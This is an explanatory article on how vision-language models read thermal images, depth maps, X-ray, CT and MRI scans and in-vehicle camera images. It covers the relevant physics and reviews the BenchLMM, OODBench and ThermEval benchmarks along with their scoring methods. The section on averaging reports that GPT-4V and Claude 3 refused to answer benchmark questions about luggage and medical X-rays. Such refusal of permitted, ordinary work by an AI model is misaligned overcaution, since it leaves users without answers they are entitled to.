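# How well vision-language models read X-ray, thermal, depth and in-vehicle camera images

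## What makes an X-ray, thermal, depth or in-vehicle image unfamiliar to a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and responds in text. OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series all include such models, and people use them to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. Most of the photographs these models are trained on are ordinary colour images, called RGB images because each pixel holds a red, a green and a blue value.

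Hospitals, airports, factories and vehicles produce many images that differ from ordinary photos. In a sensor image, the pixel values record something other than visible colour, such as the heat a surface gives off, the distance to it, or the share of an X-ray beam it absorbs. An in-vehicle camera, which faces the road or the cabin, usually does record visible colour, but a driver needs answers about the scene that photo captions rarely contain. In *SPARK*, an early set of test questions on thermal, depth and X-ray images, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2024) complained that models treat sensor images as ordinary colour pictures. They do so partly because of how they take in an image and partly because of the data they learned from.

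### From the image to the answer

Most current vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical features. A projector converts those features into a form the language model can take as input. The language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions for one example, Google's Gemma 3, which takes in an image as 896 by 896 pixels. Its encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters called SigLIP, divides the image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes features for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. This leaves 256 sets of features, called visual tokens, which each cover 56 by 56 pixels. The projector, a single linear map, converts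 each token to the width the language model uses. In the Qwen2.5-VL models that *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes, the visual tokens then go into the language model's context in the same way as word tokens, and the model draws on both while it writes.

Other models vary the details. Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer network as its projector and merges each two-by-two block of features into one token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also feeds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, to give it another source of fine detail. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) split a large image into up to twelve tiles plus a thumbnail and encode each separately. A few models, including NEO and Mono-InternVL, have no separate encoder, so the three-part account does not fit them. *What Does the Visual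 Encoder Buy?* (2026) examines both.

A standard three-part model has no dedicated input for temperature or distance. A thermal camera's output or a CT slice must first be converted to a red-green-blue image (a grey image repeats one value in all three channels), and the model then processes it like an ordinary photograph. If the encoder's features do not separate a warm engine from a cold one, the language model can only guess at the difference from the surroundings and the wording of the question. Finding out which part loses the information in practice requires testing the components separately.

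### What the encoder learned from

The usual encoders descend from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions. For a batch of such pairs, the network computes a similarity s(i,j) between image i and caption j, and training raises the probability that each image picks out its own caption:

p(caption i | image i) = exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ)

Here τ is a scaling constant and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. Training does the same with the roles of image and caption swapped. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts that SigLIP replaces this comparison across the batch with a separate match-or-no-match classification of each pair. SigLIP 2 adds self-distillation, in which the network learns to reproduce the output of another version of itself, and the prediction of masked parts of the image. It still learns to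 connect images to language from the captions.

This objective favours colour photographs because of what captions describe, as well as because such photographs are numerous. A feature helps only if it distinguishes one caption from another, and captions describe objects, colours, places and activities. Someone who posts a street photograph may write that a red car is standing outside a bakery, but will rarely mention that its engine is warm or that it is eleven metres away. Training therefore rewards the model for preserving outline, colour and texture, but hardly at all for preserving a grey level as a quantity.

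*T-CLIP* (Qazi, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP's encoder can recognise objects in thermal images by their contours but is often insensitive to their heat, so it struggles to tell a running car from a cold parked one. The team tested CLIP on matching 2,252 thermal street images with captions about heat. The unmodified model ranked the correct match first in 0.3% of searches, compared with about 0.04% by chance, and a version the team trained on thermal captions reached 7.8%. These figures show a poor fit between encoder and captions, but they do not isolate heat as the cause. Street scenes resemble one another, and so do their captions, which makes the search hard for any model. A vision-language model also wrote the captions from the colour image paired with each thermal image, so the heat they describe is inferred rather than measured.

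The shortage of suitable text is easier to establish. There are large collections of captioned photographs, such as COCO and LAION. Qazi and colleagues point out that thermal datasets mostly have only labels such as "person" or "car", and one of them, IR-500, gives every picture the same caption, "An infrared thermal image". A model trained on captions like that could learn to name the sensor without learning anything about what it measures.

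### What a pixel records

The table gives the physical meaning of a pixel in each kind of image, together with the way software usually displays it.

| Image | What the pixel value stands for | Usual display |
|---|---|---|
| Radiograph (plain X-ray) | X-ray absorption added up along the line from source to detector | Grey; bone light, air dark |
| CT slice | X-ray absorption of one small volume of the body | Grey, over a chosen range of values |
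| MRI slice | Strength of the radio signal from hydrogen nuclei in one small volume | Grey; the bright tissue depends on scan settings |
| Thermal image | Infrared radiation arriving from a surface, often converted to temperature | Grey or false colour |
| Depth map | Distance from the camera to the nearest surface | Grey or false colour; near may be light or dark |
| Luggage X-ray | X-ray absorption, usually at two beam energies | False colour by estimated type of material |
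| In-vehicle camera | Visible light; near-infrared light in many cabin cameras | Colour photograph, or grey for near-infrared |

Vision-language models can misread images by treating them as ordinary photographs, and the best-documented example comes from thermal images. In *Enhanced Vision-Language Models for Diverse Sensor Understanding*, Chung, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed a thermal image to a model that correctly identified the type of camera but then explained the bright areas as reflected sunlight, when the brightness came from emitted heat. In an image from another thermal camera, a second model mistook cool patches of road for the shade of trees, although they more likely marked places where vehicles had recently stood. It also attributed the trace left by a cup on a table to ink sticking to the surface, though the question was a little unfair because its phrase "a black mark"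 suggested ink. Since the sun does warm roads, a model that mistakes emitted heat for reflected sunlight may still pick out the right patch by day, but fail at night.

A thermal camera also responds to emissivity, the efficiency with which a material radiates heat, so two surfaces at the same temperature can look different. Qazi and colleagues give the example of lane markings, which are visible in a photograph because the paint reflects white or yellow light, but in a thermal image because paint and asphalt radiate differently. Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *ThermEval*, note that public datasets rarely include the raw measurements and instead contain false-colour images. The same scene can appear in purples and yellows under one colour map and in greens under another, with no change in the underlying signal. In a photograph, a change from purple to green would mean a different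 object or different light.

A model that has learned from photographs may make a similar mistake with a depth map by reading dark areas as shadow. In a depth map, dark areas are either near or far, depending on the convention, regardless of lighting. Depth maps also don't show flat markings. The lettering on a road sign is at the same distance as the sign around it, so no model can tell from the depth map what the sign says.

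In a photograph, the nearer object hides the one behind. A radiograph has no such rule, because the beam passes through everything on its way. If a beam of intensity I₀ crosses tissue whose absorption per unit length is μ, the detector receives

I = I₀ · exp(−∫ μ ds)

where the integral runs along the path of the beam. Every structure on the line contributes to one number. A rib in front of the lung and a rib behind it both cross the lung field, and two faint structures that happen to overlap can pass for a single dense one.

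A CT scanner takes such measurements from many angles and computes μ for each small volume separately, which removes the overlap. Radiologists express the result in Hounsfield units:

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

On a CT scan, water has the value 0 and air −1000, while dense bone can exceed +1000. A screen shows only 256 grey levels, so the viewer selects a range of values to display, called a window. A common soft-tissue window runs from about −160 to +240. In this window, lung tissue, at roughly −800, appears exactly as black as the air outside the body, while a lung window of the same slice shows the lung's vessels in detail. A model that reads the soft-tissue image like a photograph would treat the equally black areas as the same substance. It cannot recover the difference from that image alone, because the conversion to grey levels has removed it.

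The same material can also look very different from one MRI scan to another, whereas in ordinary photographs it keeps roughly the same colour. The fluid around the brain is dark with the scan settings known as T1 weighting and bright with those known as T2 weighting. MRI values also lack a fixed scale like that of CT, so a grey level has meaning only relative to the rest of the scan and its settings. The physics of depth maps, radiographs, CT and MRI explains why these images can be misread, but only testing can show how often a given model misreads them.

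### A new appearance or new knowledge

Researchers call an image out-of-distribution for a model when it differs from the model's training data, either in appearance or in the knowledge needed to interpret it. Let x be an image and y the correct answer to a question about it. A difference in appearance is a change in P(x), which describes how often each image occurs. A difference in the knowledge needed is a change in P(y|x), which describes which answer is correct given the image.

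Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, use this notation for covariate shift, the case in which the images change and the right answers do not:

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x)

Fog changes how a car looks, but the correct label is still "car". Lin and colleagues contrast this kind of change with semantic shift, where the test uses categories absent from training. They add that this definition suits vision-language models badly, because models that learn from open-ended text have no fixed list of categories. For sensor images, it is more useful to distinguish a change in P(x), the distribution of images, from a change in P(y|x), the distribution of correct answers for a given image. When P(y|x) changes, a patch that looks the same calls for a different answer.

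A thermal image can involve either change, depending on the question. To tell whether it contains a car, a model can go by the outline, and the correct answer is the same as for a photograph, so only the appearance has changed. To explain why the bonnet is bright, the model needs a new rule, because "the sun is shining on it" is a good answer for a photograph but a bad one for a thermal image. A score that combines both kinds of question will hide this difference.

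Distinguishing a change in appearance from a change in P(y|x) is useful in practice because it indicates what the model lacks. Examples of the unfamiliar look may be enough to fix a change in appearance, but a change in P(y|x) requires the model to have the relevant physics, medicine or traffic law available and to apply it. Formally, P(y|x) does not change if x includes the question and the question says that the image is thermal. The correct answer to that input was always the same, and the model had just seen few examples of that kind.

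The images in question differ a good deal on this score:

- A luggage X-ray shows scissors, bottles and laptops, which are everyday objects, through unfamiliar physics. The objects overlap, their false colours indicate material, and a pair of scissors seen end-on may be a short bar. The knowledge needed to name them is mostly ordinary.
- A medical scan changes both. The picture looks like nothing in a family album, and a person who sees every detail of it still cannot give a diagnosis without training.
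- A road-facing camera supplies what are, for the most part, ordinary photographs. The shift lies in the task. A caption would say that cars are waiting at a junction; a driver must decide who goes first, which depends on signs, speeds and the rules of the country.

Thermal images and depth maps are closer to luggage X-rays than to medical images in how little expertise they require, at least for the questions in current tests. Chung and colleagues gave twenty people 45 questions about thermal, depth and X-ray images, and they answered 95.1% correctly. The participants were recruited for their English and a university degree, not for experience with sensors, so most of the physics involved is evidently common knowledge among educated adults. This finding does not extend to harder uses, such as judging from a thermal image whether a machine part is about to fail.

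### The problem of undisclosed training data

Whether an image is unfamiliar to a model depends on the model's training data, which for most models only the developer knows. Lin and colleagues observe that most mainstream vision-language models are either closed or open only in their parameters, so researchers cannot inspect the training distribution. For most models, calling a radiograph or a dashboard picture out-of-distribution is therefore an inference. Early test collections such as BenchLMM and MultiTrust had to base that inference on how the images look and what they are used for.

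For medical and driving images, the inference has probably grown weaker with time. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* is more open than many and describes the training data by type and source: image-caption pairs from the web, scientific and technical material, 3 million PDFs from the Common Crawl web archive, and interleaved documents with their figures. Collections of this size very likely contain chest radiographs from teaching sites, CT slices from journal articles and frames from dashboard cameras, though the report doesn't give enough detail to count them. The developers also added images to thinly covered regions of their caption data, which would tend to bring in rarer kinds of picture. But an earlier Qwen model rewrote the captions, starting from the original text. If that model mistook heat for sunlight in thermal images, some of its mistakes may have entered Qwen3-VL's training data.

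The same caution applies to CLIP. Qazi and colleagues say its trouble with thermal images is likely due to training exclusively on RGB pairs. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs, but it gathered them from the internet, so they probably include some thermal images. It is safer to say that thermal images were rare in the training data and had uninformative captions than to say there were none. This is also consistent with the model that named the thermal camera correctly but was then wrong about the light.

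Familiarity also depends on the model, so a depth map may be new to one model and routine for another. *Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis* (2026) excludes ImageBind from its study of unseen image types because ImageBind's training required colour images paired with depth and thermal ones.

Calling an image out-of-distribution because models get it wrong does not explain why they get it wrong. A model that does badly on chest radiographs may have seen very few of them, or it may have seen many and learned little from the captions, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Lin and colleagues report that recent research has moved towards labelling misclassified samples as out-of-distribution. Their own method is more careful. It selects images using the scores of several contrastive models, adds a human check, and compares the selection with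 the training data of open-source models. But their images show common objects in odd settings or forms, not scans or heat maps, and no comparable check is possible for a closed model.

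## How is robustness to these images tested, and what did the first tests find?

Vision-language models are usually tested with visual question answering, in which the model answers a question about an image and a person or a program compares its answer with a reference answer. By 2023 there were many such tests, but they varied the form of the question (yes or no, multiple choice, a short phrase) much more than the kind of image, and most of the images were photographs from the internet. Cai, Song and colleagues (2023) designed *BenchLMM* to vary the kind of image instead. The test appeared in December 2023 and included what they believed were the first quantitative scores for GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images.

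### How the first test was put together

Cai and colleagues took images from public datasets and wrote new questions and answers for them. They sorted the images into three groups:

- 500 cartoons, paintings, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects
- 1,000 images from infrared cameras, X-ray machines and CT and MRI scanners
- 767 images whose questions call for specialised knowledge, such as how to drive or how to spot a defect in a manufactured part

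The table shows the seven categories that a later test also used.

| Category | Images | Source | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 200 | Four datasets of street scenes | What the scene contains; sometimes what is hottest |
| Luggage X-ray | 200 | SIXray-D | Which prohibited objects are in the bag |
| Medical X-ray | 200 | SLAKE | Which organ or disease the image shows |
| MRI | 200 | SLAKE | The same |
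| CT | 200 | SLAKE | The same |
| Satellite and aerial | 200 | DOTA | What the view from above shows |
| Road-facing camera | 250 | BDD100K | What the vehicle should do next |

Of the luggage images, 160 show a knife, scissors, a wrench, a gun or a hammer, and 40 show nothing prohibited. In the paper's example from these 40, the question is what the prohibited objects are, and the reference answer is "None". GPT-4V reported a gun, and the open model LLaVA-1.5 reported a knife and scissors. The question implies that there are prohibited objects, so a model can answer wrongly because of the wording as well as because it misread the image.

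The models answered in free text, so Cai and colleagues used ChatGPT as a grader model. It compared each answer with the reference answer and returned a score from 0.0 (totally wrong) to 1.0 (totally right). The paper calls the average of these scores accuracy, but a score of 55 doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were right, because half-right answers can also contribute to the average.

### The drop from photographs to sensor images

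GPT-4V scored 81.5 on ordinary photographs, 55.0 on infrared images and 50.0 on luggage X-rays. It declined to interpret the medical images, so it has no score for them. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which joins a CLIP encoder to a language model with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.6 on photographs and averaged 47.3 over the five kinds of sensor image, with scores ranging from 33.7 on MRI to 55.9 on medical X-rays. All nine open models, including LLaVA-1.5-13B, did worse on sensor images than on photographs, by 15 to 38 points.

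The models ranked differently on different kinds of images. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B had the best score on luggage X-rays (53.2), and Otter, which was well behind on photographs, had the best on MRI (47.8). Cai and colleagues concluded that doing better on photographs does not guarantee doing better on other kinds of images.

They also considered the objection that questions about scans may need medical knowledge, so a low score could have little to do with how the image looks. They replied that anyone can recognise a knife or a hammer, yet the models did much worse on luggage X-rays than on photographs. This is a reasonable argument that appearance affects scores, but it assumes that finding a knife in a packed bag is about as hard as answering the questions in the photograph set.

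### A second test with a better grader

In June 2024 a second team reused the images. It kept the five kinds of sensor image, the satellite and aerial views and the road-facing camera pictures, and removed every image without a standard answer. That left 1,041 of the original 1,450 images. The team tested 21 models: GPT-4V, Claude 3, Gemini Pro, Qwen-VL-Plus and 17 open models.

The team had found that ChatGPT's scores often disagreed with human ones. A correct answer could lose points because of capitalization or different wording. The team had originally asked the grader only how similar the model's answer was to the reference. In the new prompt, they also included the question, told the grader to act as a rater and allowed five scores (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100). They replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the grader. They also gave full marks to any answer identical to the reference without using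 the grader, which could give zero points when both answers were "0".

To check the new method, the team scored 20 answers per category by hand for each of 13 models. It then computed the Pearson correlation between the automatic scores a and the human scores h:

r = Σ(a − ā)(h − h̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(h − h̄)² )

A value of 1 means that the automatic scores rise and fall exactly in line with the human ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. The team tried both sets of instructions with both graders, with these average results:

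| Instructions | GPT-3.5 as grader | GPT-4 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.622 | 0.752 |
| New | 0.673 | 0.912 |

Changing only the grader raised the correlation by 0.130, and changing only the instructions raised it by 0.051. Changing both raised it by 0.290, so the new instructions helped much more with the stronger grader. With both changes, the automatic scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in the human scores (r²), up from about 39%.

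The original method's results correlated least with human judgments on GPT-4V's answers, at 0.373, compared with 0.743 for LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4V's standout scores from December 2023, 55.0 and 50.0, are therefore among the less reliable numbers in BenchLMM.

The 0.912 correlation with human scores is good evidence that the new grader gives better answers higher scores, but weaker evidence that a score of 50 means "half right". A grader that scored every answer 20 points below the human score would still correlate perfectly.

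### Scores for 21 models

The next table gives the average over all models with a score in each category, the best single result, and the two sets of scores for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Category | Average, 2024 | Best model, 2024 | LLaVA-1.5-13B, 2023 | LLaVA-1.5-13B, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 52.3 | Gemini Pro, 68.0 | 52.1 | 56.3 |
| Luggage X-ray | 40.4 | LLaVA-NeXT, 58.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 |
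| Medical X-ray | 58.1 | Claude 3, 69.5 | 55.9 | 64.1 |
| MRI | 39.8 | GPT-4V, 49.2 | 33.7 | 43.5 |
| CT | 44.9 | GPT-4V, 61.1 | 43.1 | 48.9 |
| Satellite and aerial | 58.0 | LLaVA-NeXT, 76.5 | 65.6 | 74.8 |
| Road-facing camera | 35.9 | Qwen-VL-Plus, 55.3 | 28.6 | 29.0 |

The average score was below 60 in every category, and no model reached 50 on MRI. The team concluded that these models were not robust in medical imaging or in vehicles, and that models with better general perception and instruction-following tended to score higher.

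LLaVA-1.5-13B scored higher in every category than it had six months earlier. Its weights are published, so the likely causes are the new grader and the removal of over a quarter of the images. Its average over the five kinds of sensor image rose from 47.3 to 53.7. This new average shouldn't be compared with the old 74.6 for photographs, because the team didn't regrade the photograph answers, and those scores might have risen too. GPT-4V's score barely changed on infrared images (55.0 to 54.8) but rose from 35.8 to 54.0 on road images. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4V between the tests.

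A few models that could hardly do the task pulled down the averages for luggage X-rays and for satellite and aerial images. On luggage X-rays, four models scored below 16, and the median of the 19 models with a score was 45.7, about five points above the mean. On satellite and aerial images, four models scored below 25 and most of the others scored above 55.

### How refusals change an average

GPT-4V often refused to answer questions about X-ray images, whether of luggage or of patients, and Claude 3 refused the luggage images. The team left those entries blank and averaged the rest. If A is the set of categories in which a model has a score s, its overall score is

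average = (1/|A|) · Σ s(c), summed over the categories c in A

GPT-4V came first with 57.7 and LLaVA-NeXT second with 54.5. But GPT-4V's figure covers five categories and LLaVA-NeXT's covers seven:

- GPT-4V: (54.8 + 49.2 + 61.1 + 69.3 + 54.0) / 5 = 57.7
- LLaVA-NeXT on the same five: (58.3 + 41.9 + 47.6 + 76.5 + 31.8) / 5 = 51.2

GPT-4V's lead over LLaVA-NeXT grows from 3.2 points to 6.5 when both averages leave out the two X-ray categories, which GPT-4V refused to answer. LLaVA-NeXT scored relatively well on these categories (58.5 for luggage and 67.0 for medical), so including them raised its average.

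If each score left blank because of refusals counted as zero, GPT-4V would average 41.2 and drop to 17th of the 21 models. To match LLaVA-NeXT over all seven categories, it would have needed an average of 46.6 on the two kinds of X-ray. It might well have kept its lead, since it scored 50.0 on luggage in December 2023, but that score came from the older grader. The best way to count refusals depends on the use. A clinic that needs an answer gets nothing from a refusal, while someone worried about false diagnoses may prefer a refusal to a guess.

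Refusals also changed over time. In December 2023 GPT-4V answered questions about luggage X-rays but declined to answer questions about all three kinds of medical image. By June 2024 it had scores for MRI and CT, but none for luggage. A blank in one of these tables therefore applies to one version of a model under one set of instructions, and is very little evidence of how well the model can read the image.

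### How much of the drop comes from the sensor

The main weakness of both tests is that the photographs and the sensor images came with different questions. Let s(I, Q) be a model's score on images I with questions Q. The drop that Cai and colleagues measured then has two parts:

s(photo, Q_photo) − s(sensor, Q_sensor)
= [s(photo, Q_photo) − s(photo, Q_sensor)] + [s(photo, Q_sensor) − s(sensor, Q_sensor)]

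The first bracket is the effect of switching to harder or easier questions while still using photographs, and the second is the effect of the sensor. BenchLMM gives only the sum, because nobody asked the sensor questions about photographs of the same scenes. The scenes also differ, which the formula leaves out. The baseline is somewhat uncertain too, because BenchLMM's description of how the test was built gives a source for every category except the ordinary photographs.

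The road images suggest that the first bracket can be large. They are ordinary colour pictures, yet in the December 2023 test GPT-4V scored 45.7 points lower on them than on the photograph set. Its drop was smaller on infrared images (26.5 points) and luggage X-rays (31.5 points). Cai and colleagues attribute the drop on road images to low-resolution traffic signs and the need for driving knowledge. The questions ask for actions such as going straight, turning left or turning right. If those were the only three possible answers, guessing would score about 33, and GPT-4V scored 35.8.

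The artistic images provide similar evidence. LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 59.3 on BenchLMM's questions about them. The second team drew its own sample of cartoons, paintings, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects from the same collection, COCO-O. It asked each model to describe the images and counted how often the description named the main object. On this easier task, the same model averaged 89.2. The samples and scoring differ, but a gap of about 30 points on the same kind of picture suggests that these scores depend on more than the image type.

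Cai and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison for art, using the image generator DALL-E 3 to redraw their ordinary photographs in the five artistic styles with a similar layout. LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 74.6 on the originals to an average of 57.1 on the redrawn ones, and InstructBLIP-13B fell from 72.7 to 64.0. The change of appearance probably caused much of this loss, since the scenes stayed roughly the same. Some of it could also come from the generator adding or losing an object, which would make the reference answer wrong.

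The sensor images had no control like this, although one was possible for infrared. One of the source datasets, LLVIP, pairs visible-light images with infrared ones. Asking a model the same question about both images in a pair would have measured the second bracket directly, at least for questions answerable from either image alone. MRI and CT scans can't be tested this way, because there is no photograph of the inside of a living patient's head to compare them with. At most, a test on these scans could separate recognising an organ from judging whether it is diseased.

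In the two tests, models from 2023 and early 2024 often answered the questions about these images incorrectly, but the results don't show how much the sensor itself lowered their scores.

### Letting other models choose the difficult cases

The two earlier tests chose their images by type, whereas Lin and colleagues let scoring models pick out individual cases. They started from photographs in which people had already labelled the objects: everyday scenes from the COCO and LVIS datasets, and street scenes from vehicle cameras in nuScenes and Cityscapes. Two scoring models, CLIP and BLIP-2, then rated how well each image x matched the name c of each labelled object. A pair counts as out-of-distribution for a scoring model if its score S is low, or if some other name gets a higher score:

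S(x, c) < 0.05, or S(x, c) − max S(x, c′) < 0, where c′ runs over the other names

A pair goes into the "hard" group if both scoring models flag it and into the "simple" group if only one does. People then inspect samples.

The reasoning behind this rests on how contrastive models learn. For a model that has reached the ideal solution of its training task, Lin and colleagues show that the score is

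f(x, c) = τ · log[ p(c | x) / p(c) ] + b(x)

where τ is the scaling constant from CLIP's training formula and b(x) depends only on the image. The logarithm measures how much more likely a caption becomes once one has seen the image. It is high for the main subject of a picture and low for a book on a shelf at the back of a living room, so a low score tends to mark an object that captions leave out. Real scoring models only approximate the ideal, which is why the method uses two of them.

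The team also looked for direct evidence in training data. It applied the same rules to COCO's training images, which many open models were trained on, and checked whether the accompanying texts ever mentioned the flagged objects. For 49 of 50 open models, the estimated overlap stayed below 5%, even at the upper end of its confidence interval. This suggests that the models had rarely learned to name these objects in these pictures. However, the pictures themselves were in the training data, so "out-of-distribution" has a narrower meaning here than it would for a thermal image. Many of the 50 models are different sizes of the same model family and probably share most of their training data, so they are not 50 independent cases.

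For each object, OODBench has one question on whether the image contains it and another on whether the image does not contain it, making about 40,000 questions in all. A model that always answers yes gets exactly half of them right. The results for four of the ten models tested, given as percentages of correct answers, show the general pattern.

| Model | Ordinary cases | Simple group | Hard group |
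|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |

Guessing scores 50, so GPT-4o's margin over chance shrinks from 42 points to 15. On the hard cases from LVIS, it got 41.7% right and Gemini 35.2%. With paired questions, scores below 50 mean that the models consistently denied an object more often than they consistently recognised it. Always answering yes or always answering no could not produce such scores. Either the models overlooked the objects or people would dispute the labels, and both seem possible with very small objects.

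More parameters didn't reliably help. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL beat the 7-billion version on the hard cases from COCO (80.6 against 77.7) and on both street datasets, but not on LVIS.

The poor results may follow from how the objects were selected. CLIP and BLIP-2 pick the objects they match poorly, and many vision-language models have an encoder of the same type, so it would be surprising if they did well. As written, the ranking rule also lets at most one object per image pass with each scoring model, so it will flag many ordinary objects only because they are not the main subject. Lin and colleagues accept this as part of their definition, which covers both secondary objects and objects in an unusual form, such as a cake shaped like a skateboard. But their choice of two scoring models over one, three or four relies on the tested models mostly scoring lowest with two,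 which comes close to choosing the benchmark for its difficulty.

They defend the method by comparing its results with conventional "hard samples". They used YOLOv8, an object detector, to find objects in COCO that it classified with low confidence, and asked nine models the same kind of yes-or-no questions about them. Only 206 of the 5,079 hard pairs from COCO, about 4%, were also in this second collection. The variance between models in the drop in accuracy was 4.6 times as large on the detector's cases. Gemini, for example, lost about 6 points on those and 25 on the OODBench cases. This is fairly good evidence that the method finds something other than blurred or half-hidden objects. It doesn't remove the worry about shared encoders, since a weakness that many models inherited from CLIP would also produce a similar drop in all of them.

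OODBench partly avoids the problem of unequal questions, because its yes-or-no questions have the same wording for ordinary and hard cases. It also shows again how much scores depend on the question. In a smaller experiment, OODBench asked whether an object was present, then how many there were, and then whether there were more of one object than of another. GPT-4o answered the first question correctly in 94.8% of ordinary cases and 76.4% of hard ones, a difference of 18.4 points. When it also had to count, its score on the ordinary cases fell by 46.5 points, to 48.3%.

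Lin and colleagues write that their definition should not be applied unchanged to medical or satellite images. The test also leaves out severe weather and low light. To use the method on medical scans, researchers would need scoring models that can already match a scan with its description, and medical experts to check what those models select.

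## How well do models read thermal images and depth maps?

Most infrared questions in BenchLMM asked what a street scene contained, and a model can often answer those from outlines alone. Testing whether a model reads heat requires images with known temperatures. Shrivastava and colleagues made about 1,000 such images for ThermEval, which they released in February 2026. They photographed 35 adults in offices, laboratories and parks with a camera that records a temperature for every pixel, and three annotators outlined each person's forehead, nose and chest. ThermEval has about 55,900 questions based on these images and on street images from two public datasets, FLIR and LLVIP. Its seven tasks range from naming the type of image to estimating a temperature in degrees.

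ThermEval tested 25 models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The scores below exclude one model that was given extra training on ThermEval's questions. The others answered zero-shot, meaning without examples of the task or training on it. The prompts asked for one word or one number. When a model replied in another form, a Gemini model extracted the answer from the text without seeing the image, and its extractions agreed with human checkers about 99% of the time. ThermEval's scores therefore depend much less on a grader's judgement than BenchLMM's do.

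### Recognising thermal images and counting people

The first task is to tell whether an image is thermal or RGB, and half of its 10,000 images are thermal. InternVL3-8B scored 100% on both FLIR and LLVIP, rounded to the nearest percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99% on FLIR and 100% on LLVIP, while people scored 97% and 98%. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, scored only 68% and 63%.

In the second task, models answer the same question about 2,000 thermal images, each in grey and in four false-colour schemes. Shrivastava and colleagues consider it the better test of genuine thermal understanding. But every image in it is thermal, so a model that always answers "thermal" gets full marks, and a score is only informative alongside a good score on the first task. BLIP-2 came close to always answering "thermal", scoring 43% and 53% on the first task and 93% and 98% on the second. Three models built for reading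 charts scored 50% on the first task and 0% or 1% on the second, as a model would if it always answered "RGB".

Some of the weaker models recognised thermal images much less often in certain colour schemes. On FLIR, LLaVA-1.5 recognised 98% of the images as thermal in Magma, a scheme that runs from black through purple to pale yellow, but only 13% in Spring, which runs from pink to yellow. Phi-3 recognised 98% of FLIR's Magma images but only 26% of its grey ones, probably because a grey thermal image resembles a black-and-white photograph, while unnatural colours strongly suggest that the picture did not come from an ordinary camera. The colour scheme made little difference to stronger models. InternVL3-38B and the much smaller Jina-VLM recognised essentially all the images in all five schemes.

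For the third task, models counted the people in 20,000 grey thermal images of streets. The score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the answer a and the true value t:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |a − t|

When counting people in LLVIP's elevated street views, InternVL3-38B was off by 0.48 on average and human annotators by 0.30. FLIR's road scenes were harder. LLaMA-3.2, the best vision-language model there, was off by 2.84, Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 3.55, and human annotators by 1.73. SAM-3, a smaller model designed to outline objects, had an error of 2.07, lower than that of any untrained vision-language model.

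The models nearly always counted too few people. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average signed error on FLIR was −3.51, almost as large as its absolute error. BLIP-2's signed and absolute errors were both 4.69 in size, as they would be if it answered "none" every time. If BLIP-2 did that, the FLIR images contain 4.7 people on average, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed about three-quarters of them. Both the models and human counters made most of their mistakes on crowded images, and were nearly perfect when an image showed few people or the people stood well apart.

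ThermEval tests counting only on the thermal images, not on the matching photographs in FLIR and LLVIP, so its results can't show how many of the missed pedestrians the models would have found in a photograph.

### Reading temperatures

The fourth task adds a colour bar, the printed scale that links colours to temperatures. Models have to say whether there is one, which side it is on, and what its highest and lowest values are. People made no mistakes, and most recent models made few or none. The task mainly tests whether models can read printed numbers, but a model that fails it is unlikely to estimate temperatures correctly. InternVL3-8B sometimes dropped the decimal point and read 33.5 as 335. MiniCPM-V 2.6 sometimes added 200 degrees, and it got the lowest value right in only 11% of images. Both were also among the worst at estimating temperatures afterwards.

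In the remaining tasks, models compare and estimate temperatures in images with a colour bar. In the fifth task, they identify which of two people has the hotter forehead, chest or nose, or rank these three parts of one person's body by temperature. In the sixth, they estimate the temperature at given coordinates, at a point marked by an arrow, and for a whole body part. The seventh repeats the body-part question at 2, 6 and 10 feet, although an appendix to the paper gives the distances as 1, 4 and 6 metres.

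The table compares an ordinary open model, the best open model on each question, two versions of Gemini Pro, and people. The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the others give the mean absolute error in °C, where lower is better.

| Question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Best open model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two people is hotter (chance 50%) | 44 | LLaMA-3.2, 61 | 57 | 74 | 84 |
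| Ranking three body parts (chance 17%) | 32 | InternVL3-8B, 53 | 63 | 61 | 54 |
| Temperature at coordinates | 3.21 | InternVL3-14B, 2.60 | 3.47 | 1.94 | not tested |
| Temperature at a marked point | 2.88 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 2.88 | 3.26 | 1.86 | 2.73 |
| Temperature of a body part | 2.14 | InternVL3-38B, 1.51 | 2.32 | 1.47 | 2.04 |
| Body part at 2 feet | 1.26 | InternVL3-38B, 0.89 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
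| Body part at 6 feet | 0.93 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 0.89 | 1.95 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
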